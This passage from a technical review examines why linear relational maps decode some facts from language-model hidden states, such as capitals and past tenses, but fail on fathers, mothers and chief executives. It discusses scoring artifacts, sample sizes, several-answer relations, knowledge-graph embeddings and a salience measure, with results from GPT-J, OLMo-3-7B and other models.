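Suppose all 36 settings were equally good and had independent errors. If each had a true agreement rate of 0.5 with the model, the best would score about 0.72 on 24 subjects by chance. For fathers, with nearly a thousand subjects and a true rate of 0.07, the best would score less than 0.09. The real inflation is smaller because the settings share their subjects, so their errors aren't independent. But nearly all of it should affect the small relations.

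Small relations also benefit because the scores include the eight subjects used as solved examples in the prompt and another eight used to build the map. In the capital relation, which has 24 countries, only eight are new. When the query is about a country whose capital is already given in the prompt, the network may be able to copy the answer. The father relation has nearly a thousand subjects, so including sixteen used ones makes no visible difference.

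All this makes OLMo-3-7B's high scores for countries less certain and barely touches its low scores for parents and chief executives.

### Layers and slope factors that hold scores down

GPT-J's scores have the opposite problem, because Hernandez and colleagues chose each layer by causality, and the best layer for editing tends to come earlier than the best layer for reading.

The causality score can drop at a layer where the subject's hidden state still contains everything a linear map needs, because the edit replaces only that one vector. By that point, the model may already have copied information about the original subject from earlier layers into the hidden states of later tokens, which the edit doesn't change. The later the layer, the more of this information the edit misses.

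In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the chosen layers ranged from the raw embedding to layer 11, with layer 2 used for a city's country and layer 4 for a product's maker. When Rohweder and colleagues chose layers by faithfulness in OLMo-3-7B, a layer about halfway through the network was best for 15 of 28 relations. A city's country and a product's maker are among the relations whose scores improved most from GPT-J to OLMo-3-7B. GPT-J's low scores on these two relations could well be partly due to the use of an early layer, before the network has finished enriching the subject, although the models differ in many other ways.

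This explanation fails for chief executives, whose map did badly at every layer that anyone tried in either model.

The choice of slope factor β can also lower scores. GPT-J's average faithfulness was 16 points lower with β at 1 than at 2.25, so a study that leaves it at 1 will report many more failures. A single value for all relations may also be too low for some, because the Jacobian understates the real change by a factor that varies between relations and reaches 4.3 for the birthplace associated with a name. Merullo and colleagues therefore set β separately for each relation.

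It is unclear how much this matters. The factor for capitals is nearly as high, and the map for capitals still does well at β = 2.25, so the top token can be right even when the slope is considerably wrong. For parents and chief executives in OLMo-3-7B, values of β up to 5 didn't help.

Eight examples are probably enough to build a map, since scores in GPT-J level off after about five. Merullo and colleagues found that examples the model gets wrong work as well as those it gets right, which suggests that the Jacobian depends more on the general relation than on the particular facts. A larger sample would still help if a relation were really a mixture of several, since eight examples might miss some of them.

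A stricter definition of faithfulness can also lower a score. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* scores maps against the true object and reports an average of 0.41 for the Jacobian method on GPT-J, while Hernandez and colleagues report 0.59. GPT-J gets about half of the facts wrong, so the stricter definition probably explains much of the gap.

### Names that the model takes for something else

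A map can also fail because the subject's hidden state represents the wrong entity. Rohweder and colleagues examined the tokens that a name evokes in OLMo-3-7B after the neutral prompt "X is known for". For Rolf Thommessen, an actor according to the dataset, the top token was "whistlebl", likely because of Advokatfirmaet Thommessen, a law firm known for digital whistleblowing. For the actor Barry Sobel, the top five tokens included "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which fit a Brazilian rabbi named Henry Sobel. The star rho01 Cnc evoked "machining" and "manufacturing", because CNC is also the abbreviation for computer-controlled machine tools. In each case, the end of the name seems to influence the tokens more than the beginning.

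A map that starts from the state for a law firm is unlikely to return "actor". Whether this lowers faithfulness depends on what the full model does. If the solved examples in the prompt make clear that the question is about people, the model may still answer "actor", and the map's answer won't match. If the model doesn't recover, both may give the same wrong answer, which counts as a match. Such confusions probably lower faithfulness overall, but these examples come from a separate readout of the hidden state, and Rohweder and colleagues don't report the size of the effect.

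The filter should remove most of these cases from GPT-J's scores, because a model that mistakes an actor for a law firm will rarely give his profession or his father correctly. The map for fathers fails in GPT-J too, so mistaken identity can't be the main reason that the maps for parents fail, though it may matter for occupations and constellations in OLMo-3-7B.

### Scores that rest on a handful of subjects

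Small samples can make a score too high or too low. The smallest relations in the study of OLMo-3-7B have 19 to 24 subjects, so a single subject moves the score by four or five percentage points. Capitals score 0.88 and largest cities 0.92, a difference of one country. For a score of 0.88 on 24 subjects, the usual 95% margin of error is about 13 points either way, without accounting for tuning.

GPT-J's test sets are even smaller. The gender associated with an occupation ties for the top score of 0.98, but GPT-J gets only about ten of these occupations right. Eight are used to build the map, which leaves one or two for testing. Averaging over 24 runs evens out the effect of choosing the eight at random, but it can't make up for having so few occupations, because every run draws from the same ten or so.

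Judging by the average number of correct answers, only 22 of the 46 scored relations in GPT-J have 30 or more subjects left for testing. These include three of the four relations that score below 0.20: chief executives, with about 82 subjects, and fathers and mothers, with well over 150 each. The fourth, Pokémon evolutions, has only about 21. No relation whose subject is a country reaches 30. Most of the worst failures are therefore better supported by the data than some of the best-known successes.

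### A measure that doesn't depend on tokens

Many of these faults come from comparing top tokens, so a measure that ignores tokens is a useful check. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* uses one such measure, the gain in cosine similarity mentioned earlier (Δcos). The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

The calculation starts with a text that contains a question and its correct answer. The subject's vector s is the average hidden state over all tokens of its name at a middle layer, and the object's vector o is the average over all tokens of the answer at a late layer. These layers are the same for every relation. Ridge regression on three quarters of the pairs then chooses W and b to minimise

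Σ ‖oᵢ − (Wsᵢ + b)‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the squared error of the predictions, and the second is the penalty on large matrix entries, with λ = 1. The remaining quarter of the pairs gives the score:

Δcos = mean of [cos(Ws + b, o) − cos(s, o)]

The subtraction removes any similarity the subject and object already had. For Gemma, one of the four models in the study, the penalty raised the average Δcos from 0.61 to 0.68 compared with ordinary least squares, and it narrowed the gap between training and test pairs from 0.22 to 0.15. The rankings of relations from 20 random divisions of the pairs correlated with one another at about 0.99.

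Δcos avoids several of the problems described above. It uses the object's whole name and has no slope factor, and nobody tunes the layer to the relation or scores the map on its own training pairs. But it has no filter for correct answers. The text supplies the answer whether or not the model has learned it, so a low value may only mean that the model hasn't. Δcos also compares the map with the one answer listed in the dataset, which puts relations with several right answers at a disadvantage.

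The size of Δcos is also easy to misread. In an invented example, the vectors of all chief executives consist of a shared part of length 2, which marks them as names of business people, and an individual part of length 1 at right angles to it. A map that returned only the shared part for every company would have a cosine similarity of 2/√5, or 0.89, with every chief executive. If the company's own vector had a cosine similarity of 0.25 with the chief executive's, Δcos would be 0.64. The actual Δcos for chief executives is 0.62. A relation can reach that level even if the map returns the same vector for every company, so a Δcos of 0.62 is compatible with a faithfulness near zero.

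### What agreement between two measures proves

The correlations of 0.86 to 0.90 between Δcos and faithfulness come from *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*. The study calculates faithfulness from a second regression, which predicts the final state before the answer from the subject's state. It fits and tests this regression only on facts that the model gets right. With the models' chat prompt formats, the correlations range from 0.81 to 0.92.

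This is good evidence that the overall ranking doesn't come from scoring first tokens or from counting each top prediction as simply right or wrong. If it did, a measure that does neither should rank the relations quite differently.

The agreement is weaker evidence on other points. Both measures use the same dataset, subject layer and kind of regression, so a fault in any of them affects both. If a name evokes the wrong entity, both scores are likely to fall, and if a relation has few distinct objects, both are likely to rise. The study also didn't use the Jacobian method, so the agreement doesn't directly confirm the scores of Hernandez and colleagues or Rohweder and colleagues. As the paper acknowledges, neither measure shows that the network uses anything like the fitted map when it answers. Showing that would require intervening on the hidden states.

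The correlation would also be just as high if every value of Δcos were 0.3 lower, so it doesn't show whether the levels are right. A correlation of 0.87 leaves about a quarter of the variation unexplained, so individual relations can still fall far from the trend.

Faithfulness and causality are clearly related in GPT-J, but their correlation of 0.84 needs even more caution because it is partly a result of tuning. Hernandez and colleagues chose β = 2.25 because it gave the best agreement between the two measures. At β = 1 the correlation is 0.58. It also falls from 0.84 to 0.74 if they choose the layer and the number of singular values for faithfulness instead of causality.

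### Judging a reported failure

When a study reports that a relation has no linear map, these checks help to decide how seriously to take it:

- Count the subjects that the model answers correctly and that played no part in building the map. With fewer than about 30, a low score may be noise.
- Look at the objects' first tokens. If many objects share one, the score is too high, and a failure in spite of that is more convincing.
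- Compare the score with that of a constant answer. A score of 0.5 can be a failure for a relation with two objects and a fair success for one with 160.
- Check whether anyone searched over layers and slope factors. Chief executives fail even after such a search, whereas a low score at one early layer with β = 1 shows very little.
- See whether edits through the inverted map work. If they do, as for currencies in GPT-J, the matrix may be sound and the fault may lie in the anchor or the slope.
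- Try a few of the subjects' names in a neutral prompt, to make sure that the model has the intended person, company or star in its hidden state.

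## Can a linear map handle relations with several right answers?

Canada has two official languages, so a question about its official language has two right answers, but an affine map returns only one vector for Canada. Several right answers are therefore an obvious suspect when a relation resists linear decoding. Relations differ in how many objects a subject can have and how many subjects an object can have:

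| Type | Objects per subject | Subjects per object | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | one | one | country to capital |
| Many-to-one | one | several | landmark to country |
| One-to-many | several | one | country to its cities |
| Many-to-many | several | several | country to official language |

A relation can have a different type in a dataset than in the world. The 47-relation dataset lists a single language for each of its 24 countries, which turns a many-to-many relation into a many-to-one one. Fatherhood is many-to-one because siblings share a father, but the dataset has 968 fathers for 991 people, so the relation is almost one-to-one there.

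An affine map can in principle handle many-to-one relations, because it can send many different inputs to the same output. Relations in which one subject has several objects are harder.

### One vector can favour several objects

The decoder head can give several tokens high scores at once. Ignoring the final normalisation, it gives each token t the score uₜ · o, where uₜ is a fixed vector for the token and o is the output state. If the vectors for English and French have length 1 and are at right angles, the output state u_English + u_French gives both tokens a score of 1, and gives 0 to any token whose vector is at right angles to both.

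A state of 4,096 numbers can represent many answers at once, because random directions in so large a space are nearly at right angles. If a state were the sum of three random token vectors, each of those tokens would score about 1, while the highest of 100,000 other tokens would score only about 0.12. Real token vectors aren't random, though, and a wrong answer that resembles two right ones can also score high. If its vector lies halfway between theirs, its score is the average of theirs, so it can't rank below both.

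A linear map can produce such a sum if the subject's hidden state already contains both answers as separate parts, since W(a + b) = Wa + Wb. This is plausible given a recent result on how transformers can store facts. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) prove that a one-layer transformer can store R facts about each of N subjects in vectors whose dimension grows only with R log N. In their construction, each subject's vector is a stack of blocks, one per relation, and the rest of the network selects the block for the relation in the question. For any fixed relation, this selection is linear, so if the block held the sum of two answers, the same operation would return both. But the proof covers only one-to-one relations and doesn't establish how much larger the blocks would have to be to hold several answers.

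There is also direct evidence that language models favour several answers at once. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (Yan and Jia, 2025) tested Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B by asking for three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. Yan and Jia kept only the cases where the model gave three correct answers. For Llama, these were 122 of 168 countries but only 261 of 2,077 artists and 1,285 of 8,790 actors. They then decoded what each layer added to the state at the last token.

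Attention mainly supplied information about the subject. From the middle layers on, the multi-layer perceptrons raised the scores of all three answers, including any that the model had already given. Around layer 28 of 32, attention and the perceptrons began to lower the scores of the answers already given. So the model already retrieves the second city before it has named the first.

This doesn't show that a linear map would do the same, because the perceptrons that raise the scores are nonlinear. The model was also prompted for a list, and a prompt for a single answer may not raise the other answers' scores as much. An affine map from the subject's state couldn't produce the list by itself, because it would return the same vector at every step. Something else would have to rule out the answers already given.

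### What follows from requiring an exact equation

A stricter definition of linearity does run into trouble with several answers. Nedumpozhimana and colleagues apply one matrix to the subject's vector a and another to the object's vector x. They count a relation as linearly encoded if there are matrices L and R such that

La + Rx = 0

exactly when a and x are related. The "exactly when" matters, because without it L = R = 0 would satisfy the equation for every relation.

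Now take three true pairs: Canada–English, Canada–French and UK–English.

1. The two Canadian pairs give R·English = −L·Canada = R·French.
2. The British pair gives L·UK = −R·English.
3. Together they give L·UK + R·French = 0, so the definition makes French an official language of the UK.

In general, two subjects that share one object must share all their objects. This completion argument rules out most many-to-many relations, because in most of them some subjects share some objects but not all. It doesn't rule out one-to-many relations. If every city belongs to only one country, R can send all of a country's cities to the same point without producing any false pairs.

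The argument also holds for nonlinear functions. Its three steps still work if any function f(a) replaces La and any function g(x) replaces −Rx. The problem comes from requiring related subjects and objects to map to exactly the same point, so a relation may fail this definition without being nonlinear.

The contradiction in this example disappears if true pairs only have to match approximately. Suppose the two matrices place the four items on a line, with the UK at 0, English at 1/3, Canada at 2/3 and French at 1. Each true pair is 1/3 apart and the false pair, the UK and French, is 1 apart, so any cut-off between 1/3 and 1 separates them.

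### The experiment on 40 word relations

Nedumpozhimana and colleagues allow for imperfect fits by measuring how nearly a relation satisfies the equation. They look for matrices that make the squared length of La + Rx as small as possible on related pairs while keeping it at 1 or more on every unrelated pair. The relation's error is the average squared length over the related pairs. To make the search practical, they let the matrices only stretch or shrink the main directions in which the related pairs vary. This turns the search into a linear programme, a standard type of optimisation problem.

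They tested 40 relations from BATS, a collection of word pairs for testing analogies. Ten concern inflection, ten word formation, ten meaning (lexical relations such as part to whole) and ten encyclopedic facts. BATS has 50 entries for each relation, and the team wrote 50 more. When a word had several partners, they counted each combination as a separate pair. They used all combinations that weren't on the list as unrelated pairs.

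| Relations | Related pairs per relation | Average | Error in GloVe | Error in RoBERTa | Error in ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word formation | 101–202 | 125 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Encyclopedic | 104–284 | 177 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Lexical | 209–1,988 | 965 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

Inflection also had an error of 0 in all three. Among the lexical relations, part to whole had errors between 1.11 and 1.30. Binary antonyms, which involve fewer many-to-many pairs, had errors of about 0.33. Nedumpozhimana and colleagues conclude that one-to-one relations are more likely to be encoded linearly, and that one-to-many and many-to-many relations are harder to approximate.

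The zeros are weaker evidence than they look, because a matrix can produce them whatever the words mean. A GloVe vector has 300 numbers, so a pair of words has 600. Even 202 related pairs span at most 202 dimensions, so a matrix whose rows are orthogonal to every related pair maps each pair to exactly zero.

They also have to return something other than zero for every unrelated pair, but this is easy for a one-to-one relation. Take 100 adjectives and their comparatives, and suppose that no word's vector is a weighted sum of the others on its side, which is almost certain for 100 random vectors of 300 numbers. Then no weighted sum of true pairs gives the false pair big–faster. To get "big" in the first half, the sum must include big–bigger once and no other pair, which puts "bigger" in the second half. So some spare dimension separates big–faster from the true pairs, and making the matrix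 entries larger brings the squared length of the output for big–faster up to 1.

The argument would also work if someone shuffled the comparatives so that "big" was paired with "faster". The error would still be zero, although the pairs would no longer follow a grammatical pattern. The team also gave random vectors to words missing from GloVe, and the error would still be zero with those. To distinguish a real pattern from spare capacity in the matrices, one would have to fit them on some pairs and test them on others, or repeat the fit with shuffled pairs. Nedumpozhimana and colleagues report neither test. The evidence that decoder models such as GPT-J handle inflection linearly is better, because *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* tests the maps on words that were not used to build them.

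The errors above zero have a similar problem. Write r(a, x) for La + Rx. For any vectors and any matrices,

r(UK, French) = r(UK, English) − r(Canada, English) + r(Canada, French)

If the left side must have a length of at least 1, the terms for the three true pairs on the right can't all be shorter than 1/3. Their average squared length is therefore at least 1/9, or 0.11, even in an ideal language model. So part of each error comes from the list of who is related to whom, and no model could remove it. This may be why the errors are so similar in GloVe and in the two transformers, RoBERTa and ModernBERT. Nedumpozhimana and colleagues interpret the transformers' slightly lower averages as a sign that newer models are more linear. But the transformers' vectors also have more dimensions than GloVe's, which leaves more of them spare.

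The same reasoning fits two of the study's examples. India–English had a higher error than India–Hindi or India–Malayalam, and banana–green was among the pairs with higher errors. English and green are also paired with many other words, so India–English and banana–green appear in many equations like the one above.

One of the relations with zero error supports the completion argument's conclusion about one-to-many relations. This relation, the largest in word formation, has 202 related pairs and apparently 20,200 unrelated ones. That makes 20,402 combinations, or 101 × 202, so each word on the smaller side has two partners on average, and each word on the larger side has one. The relation is therefore one-to-many or many-to-one, depending on the direction, and its error is still zero. The obstacle for a linear map is partial overlap between the subjects' objects, and comparing one-to-one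 relations with all others obscures this.

Matrices with an error above zero can still separate true pairs from false ones. In the example on the line, the separation is perfect at an error of 0.11. Separation could also be perfect at an average error of 0.46, as long as every true pair stays below 1. For part to whole, the average exceeds 1, so some true pairs must lie further from zero than the nearest false pairs, and these particular matrices fail to separate the two groups. Nedumpozhimana and colleagues don't report how many pairs a cut-off would sort correctly.

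### Translation and bilinear models

Researchers on knowledge graphs (large databases of triples) met the same limit years earlier. Their programs learn a vector for every entity and use the vectors to predict missing facts. As *BoxE* (2020) explains, the first well-known model of this type, TransE, represents a relation by a vector r and counts a triple as true if

s + r = o

If a relation adds a fixed vector r to the subject's vector, then Canada + r = English and Canada + r = French, so English and French must have the same vector. In training, the equations only have to hold approximately, so the two languages end up close together instead of identical. Symmetric relations are also awkward. *Toward Understanding The Effect Of Loss function* (2019) points out that they force r to be zero, because if A and B are married, then A + r = B and B + r = A.

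Adding matrices to the model doesn't remove the limit. STransE, for instance, applies one matrix to the subject and another to the object before adding r, so its equation is La + Rx = 0 with an extra constant. Kazemi and Poole proved in 2018 that TransE, STransE and similar models all obey the completion rule. *From Knowledge Graph Embedding to Ontology Embedding* (2018) restates their result: if one entity has a relation to every member of a set, and a second entity has it to one member, the second must have it to all of them.

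Bilinear models avoid the rule because they score a pair by multiplication:

score(s, o) = sᵀMo

M is a matrix for the relation, and a pair counts as true if its score is high enough. Two dimensions are enough for the Canada example. If M leaves vectors unchanged, and English = (1, 0), French = (0, 1), Canada = (1, 1) and UK = (1, 0), then the three true pairs score 1 and UK–French scores 0.

Several bilinear models are fully expressive. *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction* (2020) defines this as the ability to separate true triples from false ones in any valid graph, given suitable vectors. The guarantee can require very long vectors. According to *Learning Representations of Entities and Relations* (2022), the published proof for one such model, ComplEx, uses as many dimensions as the number of entities multiplied by the number of relations, which is 10,000 for 1,000 entities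 and 10 relations. Shorter vectors may be enough for a particular graph.

An LRE read through the decoder head is itself a bilinear model. The score for token t is

uₜ · (βWs + b) = β uₜᵀWs + uₜ · b

The first term is the product of the subject's state, a matrix and the token's vector, and the second is a fixed amount for each token. The completion argument therefore doesn't apply to an LRE as long as we rank tokens by score rather than require the output to equal one exact vector.

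Language models can develop a bilinear structure of their own. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied the reversal curse in *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*. A model with this problem learns "A is the parent of B" but tends to miss that B is the child of A. They invented 1,000 families of ten people, linked by eight relations such as husband, mother and son. For half the families, they left out all statements about fathers and mothers, which a model can work out from the remaining facts. They trained 27 small transformers from scratch with different random seeds and strengths of weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

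All 27 models learned the training facts perfectly. Those trained with weak weight decay failed on the missing parents. With stronger weight decay, some models got nearly all of them right, while others still failed. Kim and colleagues compared one successful model and one failed model using three probes: an LRE, a translation and a bilinear matrix. Guessing from the family and the relation alone would give the right person one time in three. In the successful model, the bilinear probe exceeded 95% accuracy in the middle layers, while the other two stayed close to or below the guessing rate. In the failed model, all three did poorly on average.

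The successful model's matrices also combined as the family relations do. Swapping the rows and columns of the matrix for "husband" gave a usable matrix for "wife", and multiplying the matrices for "husband" and "mother" gave one for "father".

The comparison isn't quite even. Kim and colleagues trained the bilinear probe on 1,250 people, while the LRE came from ten examples per relation, although using 500 didn't improve it. The bilinear probe also receives the hidden states of both people and only has to recognise a match, whereas the LRE has to produce the name. So the result shows that information about relatives is present in a form a matrix can use, but not that the network answers questions by multiplying by that matrix.

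The study also provides little evidence about relations with several right answers, because nobody in its sample families has more than one son, daughter, brother or sister. Kim and colleagues leave open whether large pretrained models contain similar structures.

### Do several right answers explain the low scores?

The usual LRE test can't show whether a map handles several answers, because it checks only one per subject. Hernandez and colleagues list a single object for each subject, even for fruits that come in several colours. They argue that this doesn't affect their results, since they compare the map's output with whichever object the model predicts. But their filter for correct answers removes a fruit if GPT-J predicts a different colour that is also right. GPT-J predicted the listed outside colour for only about 12 of 30 fruits, and the listed inside colour for 10 of 36.

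For the subjects that remain, the test can be too lenient or too strict. If GPT-J gives English a probability of 60% and French 35% for Canada, a map that gives English 99% and French almost nothing counts as a perfect match. If GPT-J instead gives English 48% and French 47%, a map that swaps these two numbers counts as a failure, even though it reproduces the model's probabilities almost exactly.

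Near-ties like this could lower the scores of relations with several answers, but there is no sign of a general effect in GPT-J. In 13 of the scored relations, a second answer would often be right: fruit colours (inside and outside), a country's language, occupation, university, instrument, work location, the country of a food, antonym, superclass, the type of person for a task, the task done by a tool, and a superhero's archnemesis. The list is partly a matter of judgement. Faithfulness for these 13 averages 0.59, the same as the average for all relations. Archnemeses and tools score lowest of the 13, and near-ties may have contributed, since a knife, for example, can cut, slice or chop.

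A better test would compare all the probabilities. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* provides a method, which trains a linear classifier on the hidden state to reproduce the model's probabilities for a chosen set of answers. For two answers, the condition for a perfect fit is

log [p(English) / p(French)] = (w_English − w_French) · s + constant

A linear function can be near zero for Canada and large for the UK, so having several right answers is no obstacle here either. In the experiments, the trained classifier reproduced the models' judgements of tense and truthfulness well, while an LRE came close only on truthfulness. The LRE needed a different prompt, which may account for part of the gap. But the study covers only questions with one well-defined answer, such as the tense of a sentence, and proposes broader data for future work.

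Several right answers can't explain the worst failures. Everyone in the dataset has one father and one mother, and a company usually has one chief executive at a time. Yet these three relations score lowest in GPT-J, and Rohweder and colleagues found the same in OLMo-3-7B. Chief executives are the least clear-cut of the three, because old texts name former ones, and a model may give similar probabilities to two names that were right at different times. But edits through the inverted map fail for chief executives about as often as for fathers, which near-ties alone wouldn't explain. In all three relations, nearly every subject has its own answer.

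## Why do relations that lead to unique names fail most?

Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there are too many names of people and companies for a model to encode them reliably in a linear way at a single layer. They think the model relies instead on something more complicated, possibly spread over several layers. This explanation concerns the size of the range, which is different from k, the mean number of subjects that share an object. The father relation has both a very large range and a very low k. Capitals also have a very low k, but the dataset contains only 24 of them.

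### Is the range too large?

The table lists relations in which nearly every subject has its own answer.

| Relation | Subjects | Distinct objects | k | Faithfulness in GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative | 68 | 57 | 1.2 | 0.98 |
| Past tense | 76 | 76 | 1.0 | 0.95 |
| Superlative | 80 | 79 | 1.0 | 0.93 |
| Largest city | 24 | 24 | 1.0 | 0.92 |
| Capital | 24 | 24 | 1.0 | 0.88 |
| Antonym | 100 | 95 | 1.1 | 0.69 |
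| Lead singer's band | 21 | 21 | 1.0 | 0.64 |
| Superhero's secret identity | 100 | 100 | 1.0 | 0.44 |
| Superhero's archnemesis | 96 | 90 | 1.1 | 0.30 |
| Pokémon evolution | 44 | 44 | 1.0 | 0.15 |
| Mother | 994 | 962 | 1.0 | 0.14 |
| Father | 991 | 968 | 1.0 | 0.07 |
| Company's chief executive | 298 | 287 | 1.0 | 0.06 |

Among relations with k close to 1, faithfulness still varies from 0.06 to 0.98, so unique answers can't fully explain the failures. The largest ranges are at the bottom of the table, which fits the suggestion better. But the number of distinct objects in a dataset depends partly on how many facts the researchers collected. If they had kept only 24 of the 991 people, the range would shrink to about 24 fathers, and the map would presumably still miss nine in ten of them. The number of objects the model has to distinguish in general could matter instead. But grammatical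 relations also have large ranges by that measure, since English has thousands of verbs and most have their own past tense.

The model doesn't have to store past tenses one by one, because "walked" follows from "walk" by a rule. No rule leads from "France" to "Paris", so capitals are the better counterexample to the idea that uniqueness is the obstacle. But there are only about 200 countries, so capitals provide little evidence about relations with very large ranges.

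Arithmetic relations allow a test with more objects. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* includes 50 of them, such as "number plus 13" and "number minus 6". Each has between 101 and 201 numbers as subjects, and every subject has a different answer. A compressed model trained on three quarters of these relations produced linear maps for the rest that gave the right answer 96% of the time on average. So a linear map can pick out one of nearly 200 unique objects from GPT-J's vectors. Unlike people and their fathers, however, the subjects and objects in these relations share a numerical order.

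The proof by Ravfogel and colleagues covers random one-to-one pairings, which have no order to exploit. The dimension required grows with the logarithm of the number of subjects, so going from 24 to 968 subjects only about doubles it. Small transformers that the team trained from scratch also learned subject vectors close to sums of their answers' vectors. A few hundred or a thousand names therefore don't exceed any strict limit on linear encoding, though these results don't prove that GPT-J stores fathers this way.

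Range size, the number of distinct objects in a relation, still predicts faithfulness well for some relations. Among the 28 relations whose subjects are names or named entities, the rank correlation between the two is about −0.71 in GPT-J and −0.69 in OLMo-3-7B. Among the other 18 scored relations in GPT-J, mostly grammar and common sense, it is about −0.08. Some of the strong correlation comes from relations with two to six objects, where guessing can produce a good score. The rest suggests that relations with large ranges of names tend to have some other property that makes linear decoding difficult.

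### What a name evokes before anyone asks a question

Rohweder and colleagues think this other factor is salience, or how readily the subject's hidden state evokes the object before any relation is named. On this view, a map for capitals works because the state for France already favors "Paris", whereas the state for a violinist does little to favor his father's name.

To measure salience they built the entity lens, a variant of the Jacobian lens that Gurnee and colleagues published in 2026. It works as follows:

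1. Put the subject into the sentence "X is known for", which is the same for all relations, and record the hidden state at the last token of the name. In OLMo-3-7B they always use layer 17, about halfway through the network.
2. Put other entities of the same type, such as other countries, into the same sentence. For each of them, compute the Jacobian from its hidden state to the model's final state.
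3. Multiply the subject's hidden state by each Jacobian and average the results.
4. Decode the average into a ranking of the whole vocabulary.
5. Separately, ask the model the real question, with eight solved examples in the prompt, and find the rank of its answer in the list from step 4.

No relation, and no object of a relation, plays any part in the first four steps. The score for a relation is

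A = −median of log₁₀(rank)

so a score of −1 means that the model's answer typically ranks tenth, and −4 that it ranks ten-thousandth.

The lens comes in two versions. The noncontrastive one multiplies the Jacobians by the subject's state s, as in step 3, while the contrastive one uses the difference s − sᵢ between the subject and each reference entity:

noncontrastive: mean of Jᵢs

contrastive: mean of Jᵢ(s − sᵢ)

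The subtraction removes what the references share. For Russia, with Spain and Italy as references, it should demote "Europe" and leave "vodka" and "Kremlin". It can also remove the answer if the references share it. When Rohweder and colleagues read out French-speaking people with eight other French speakers as references, the word "French" fell to a median rank of 665, compared with 47 when the references spoke other languages. Without the subtraction, the rank stayed between 55 and 82 whatever the references. The team therefore came to prefer the noncontrastive version, although their main result uses the contrastive one.

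That result is a rank correlation of 0.7355 between the lens score and faithfulness over the 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B. They checked several other explanations:

- **Subjects per object.** By itself, k correlates only weakly with faithfulness (0.355) and hardly at all with the lens score (0.086). Controlling for it raises the main correlation to 0.757.
- **Answer frequency.** Some tokens are likely in any context, which they estimated by averaging each answer's log probability after ten generic openings. This predicts neither measure. Controlling for it gives 0.755, and controlling for both it and k gives 0.784.
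- **Subject type.** Eleven of the 28 relations are about people. Leaving out one type of subject at a time gives correlations between 0.696 and 0.799.

The analysis did not control for the number of distinct objects, which predicts faithfulness much better than k does. That number correlates with the lens score at about −0.53, so the two overlap. Holding it constant lowers the correlation between lens score and faithfulness to about 0.60, so salience, as measured by the lens score, still predicts some variation in faithfulness that the number of distinct objects does not.

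The lens does especially well among relations with unique answers. The next table lists the eight relations with k = 1.0 in OLMo-3-7B, with lens scores converted back to ranks.

| Relation | Distinct objects | Typical rank of the answer in the lens | Faithfulness in OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest city | 24 | 6 | 0.92 |
| Capital | 24 | 7 | 0.88 |
| Lead singer's band | 21 | 31 | 0.86 |
| Superhero's secret identity | 100 | 420 | 0.50 |
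| Pokémon evolution | 44 | 2,800 | 0.32 |
| Father | 968 | 5,100 | 0.07 |
| Mother | 962 | 15,000 | 0.07 |
| Company's chief executive | 287 | 32,000 | 0.05 |

The two rankings agree exactly, apart from the tie between fathers and mothers. For example, the map finds singers' bands, which the singers tend to evoke, but fails for people's parents, whom they hardly evoke. The agreement could partly be luck, because there are only eight relations and three of them have 24 subjects or fewer. The ranges also tend to grow towards the bottom of the table.

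### Why low salience isn't enough

Salience doesn't explain everything, because relations with equally obscure answers can have very different scores. Companies evoke their headquarters about as weakly as people evoke their mothers, with typical ranks of about 17,000 and 15,000, but faithfulness is 0.54 for headquarters and 0.07 for mothers. Similarly, an athlete's position ranks about 4,400th and a person's father about 5,100th, but the maps score 0.61 for position and 0.07 for father.

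Rohweder and colleagues express such gaps as residuals, the distance between a relation's actual faithfulness and a straight line fitted to all the relations except the two about years. Fathers (−0.381), mothers (−0.299) and chief executives (−0.260) have three of the largest negative residuals. For fathers, the line predicts about 0.45, compared with an average of 0.66 across relations, but the actual score is about 0.07. Low salience thus accounts for about a third of the gap between fathers and the average relation, and a little over half of the gap for chief executives.

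The largest positive residuals are for the gender of a name (+0.289), the university someone attended (+0.258) and the continent of a landmark (+0.239). These maps can match the model's output by selecting from very few answers or by returning a default such as "University". Across relations, residuals rise with k (correlation 0.60). Rohweder and colleagues conclude that the lens works best for relations with a moderate k, and that the task is so hard for parents and chief executives that details of the representation make no difference.

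The table of unique answers suggests a more specific explanation. The lens gives the answer's rank in the whole vocabulary, but a map mainly has to rank it above other answers of the same kind. Suppose the anchor for athletes' positions raises all 14 positions above every other token. The right position then has to outrank only 13 others, so a slight preference for it in the athlete's hidden state is enough, even if it ranked 4,400th in the lens. If an anchor raises people's names instead, the father's name has to outrank hundreds or thousands of others. Range size and salience would then both matter, because a larger range requires a stronger preference for the right object. Ranking the answer only among the relation's possible objects would test this, but Rohweder and colleagues do not report that ranking.

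### How good is the evidence for salience?

Rohweder and colleagues also measured how often a model mentions the object unprompted, which requires neither the lens nor a Jacobian. For 14 relations, they let OLMo-3-7B write 90 tokens after each of two neutral openings, such as "X is best known for", and checked whether a distinctive word of the true object appeared. The country appeared for 96% of cities, the capital for 29% of countries, and the father for 11% of people. These rates correlate at 0.57 with how often the lens places the object in its top five, and at about 0.70 with faithfulness over the 14 relations. So a relation's map tends to work when the model mentions the object unprompted.

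The results from other models are less clear. The table compares the entity lens with the logit lens, which uses no Jacobian. The numbers are correlations with faithfulness.

| Model | Contrastive entity lens | Noncontrastive entity lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 8B Base | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
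| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.50 | 0.51 | −0.20 |
| GPT-J | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.47 |

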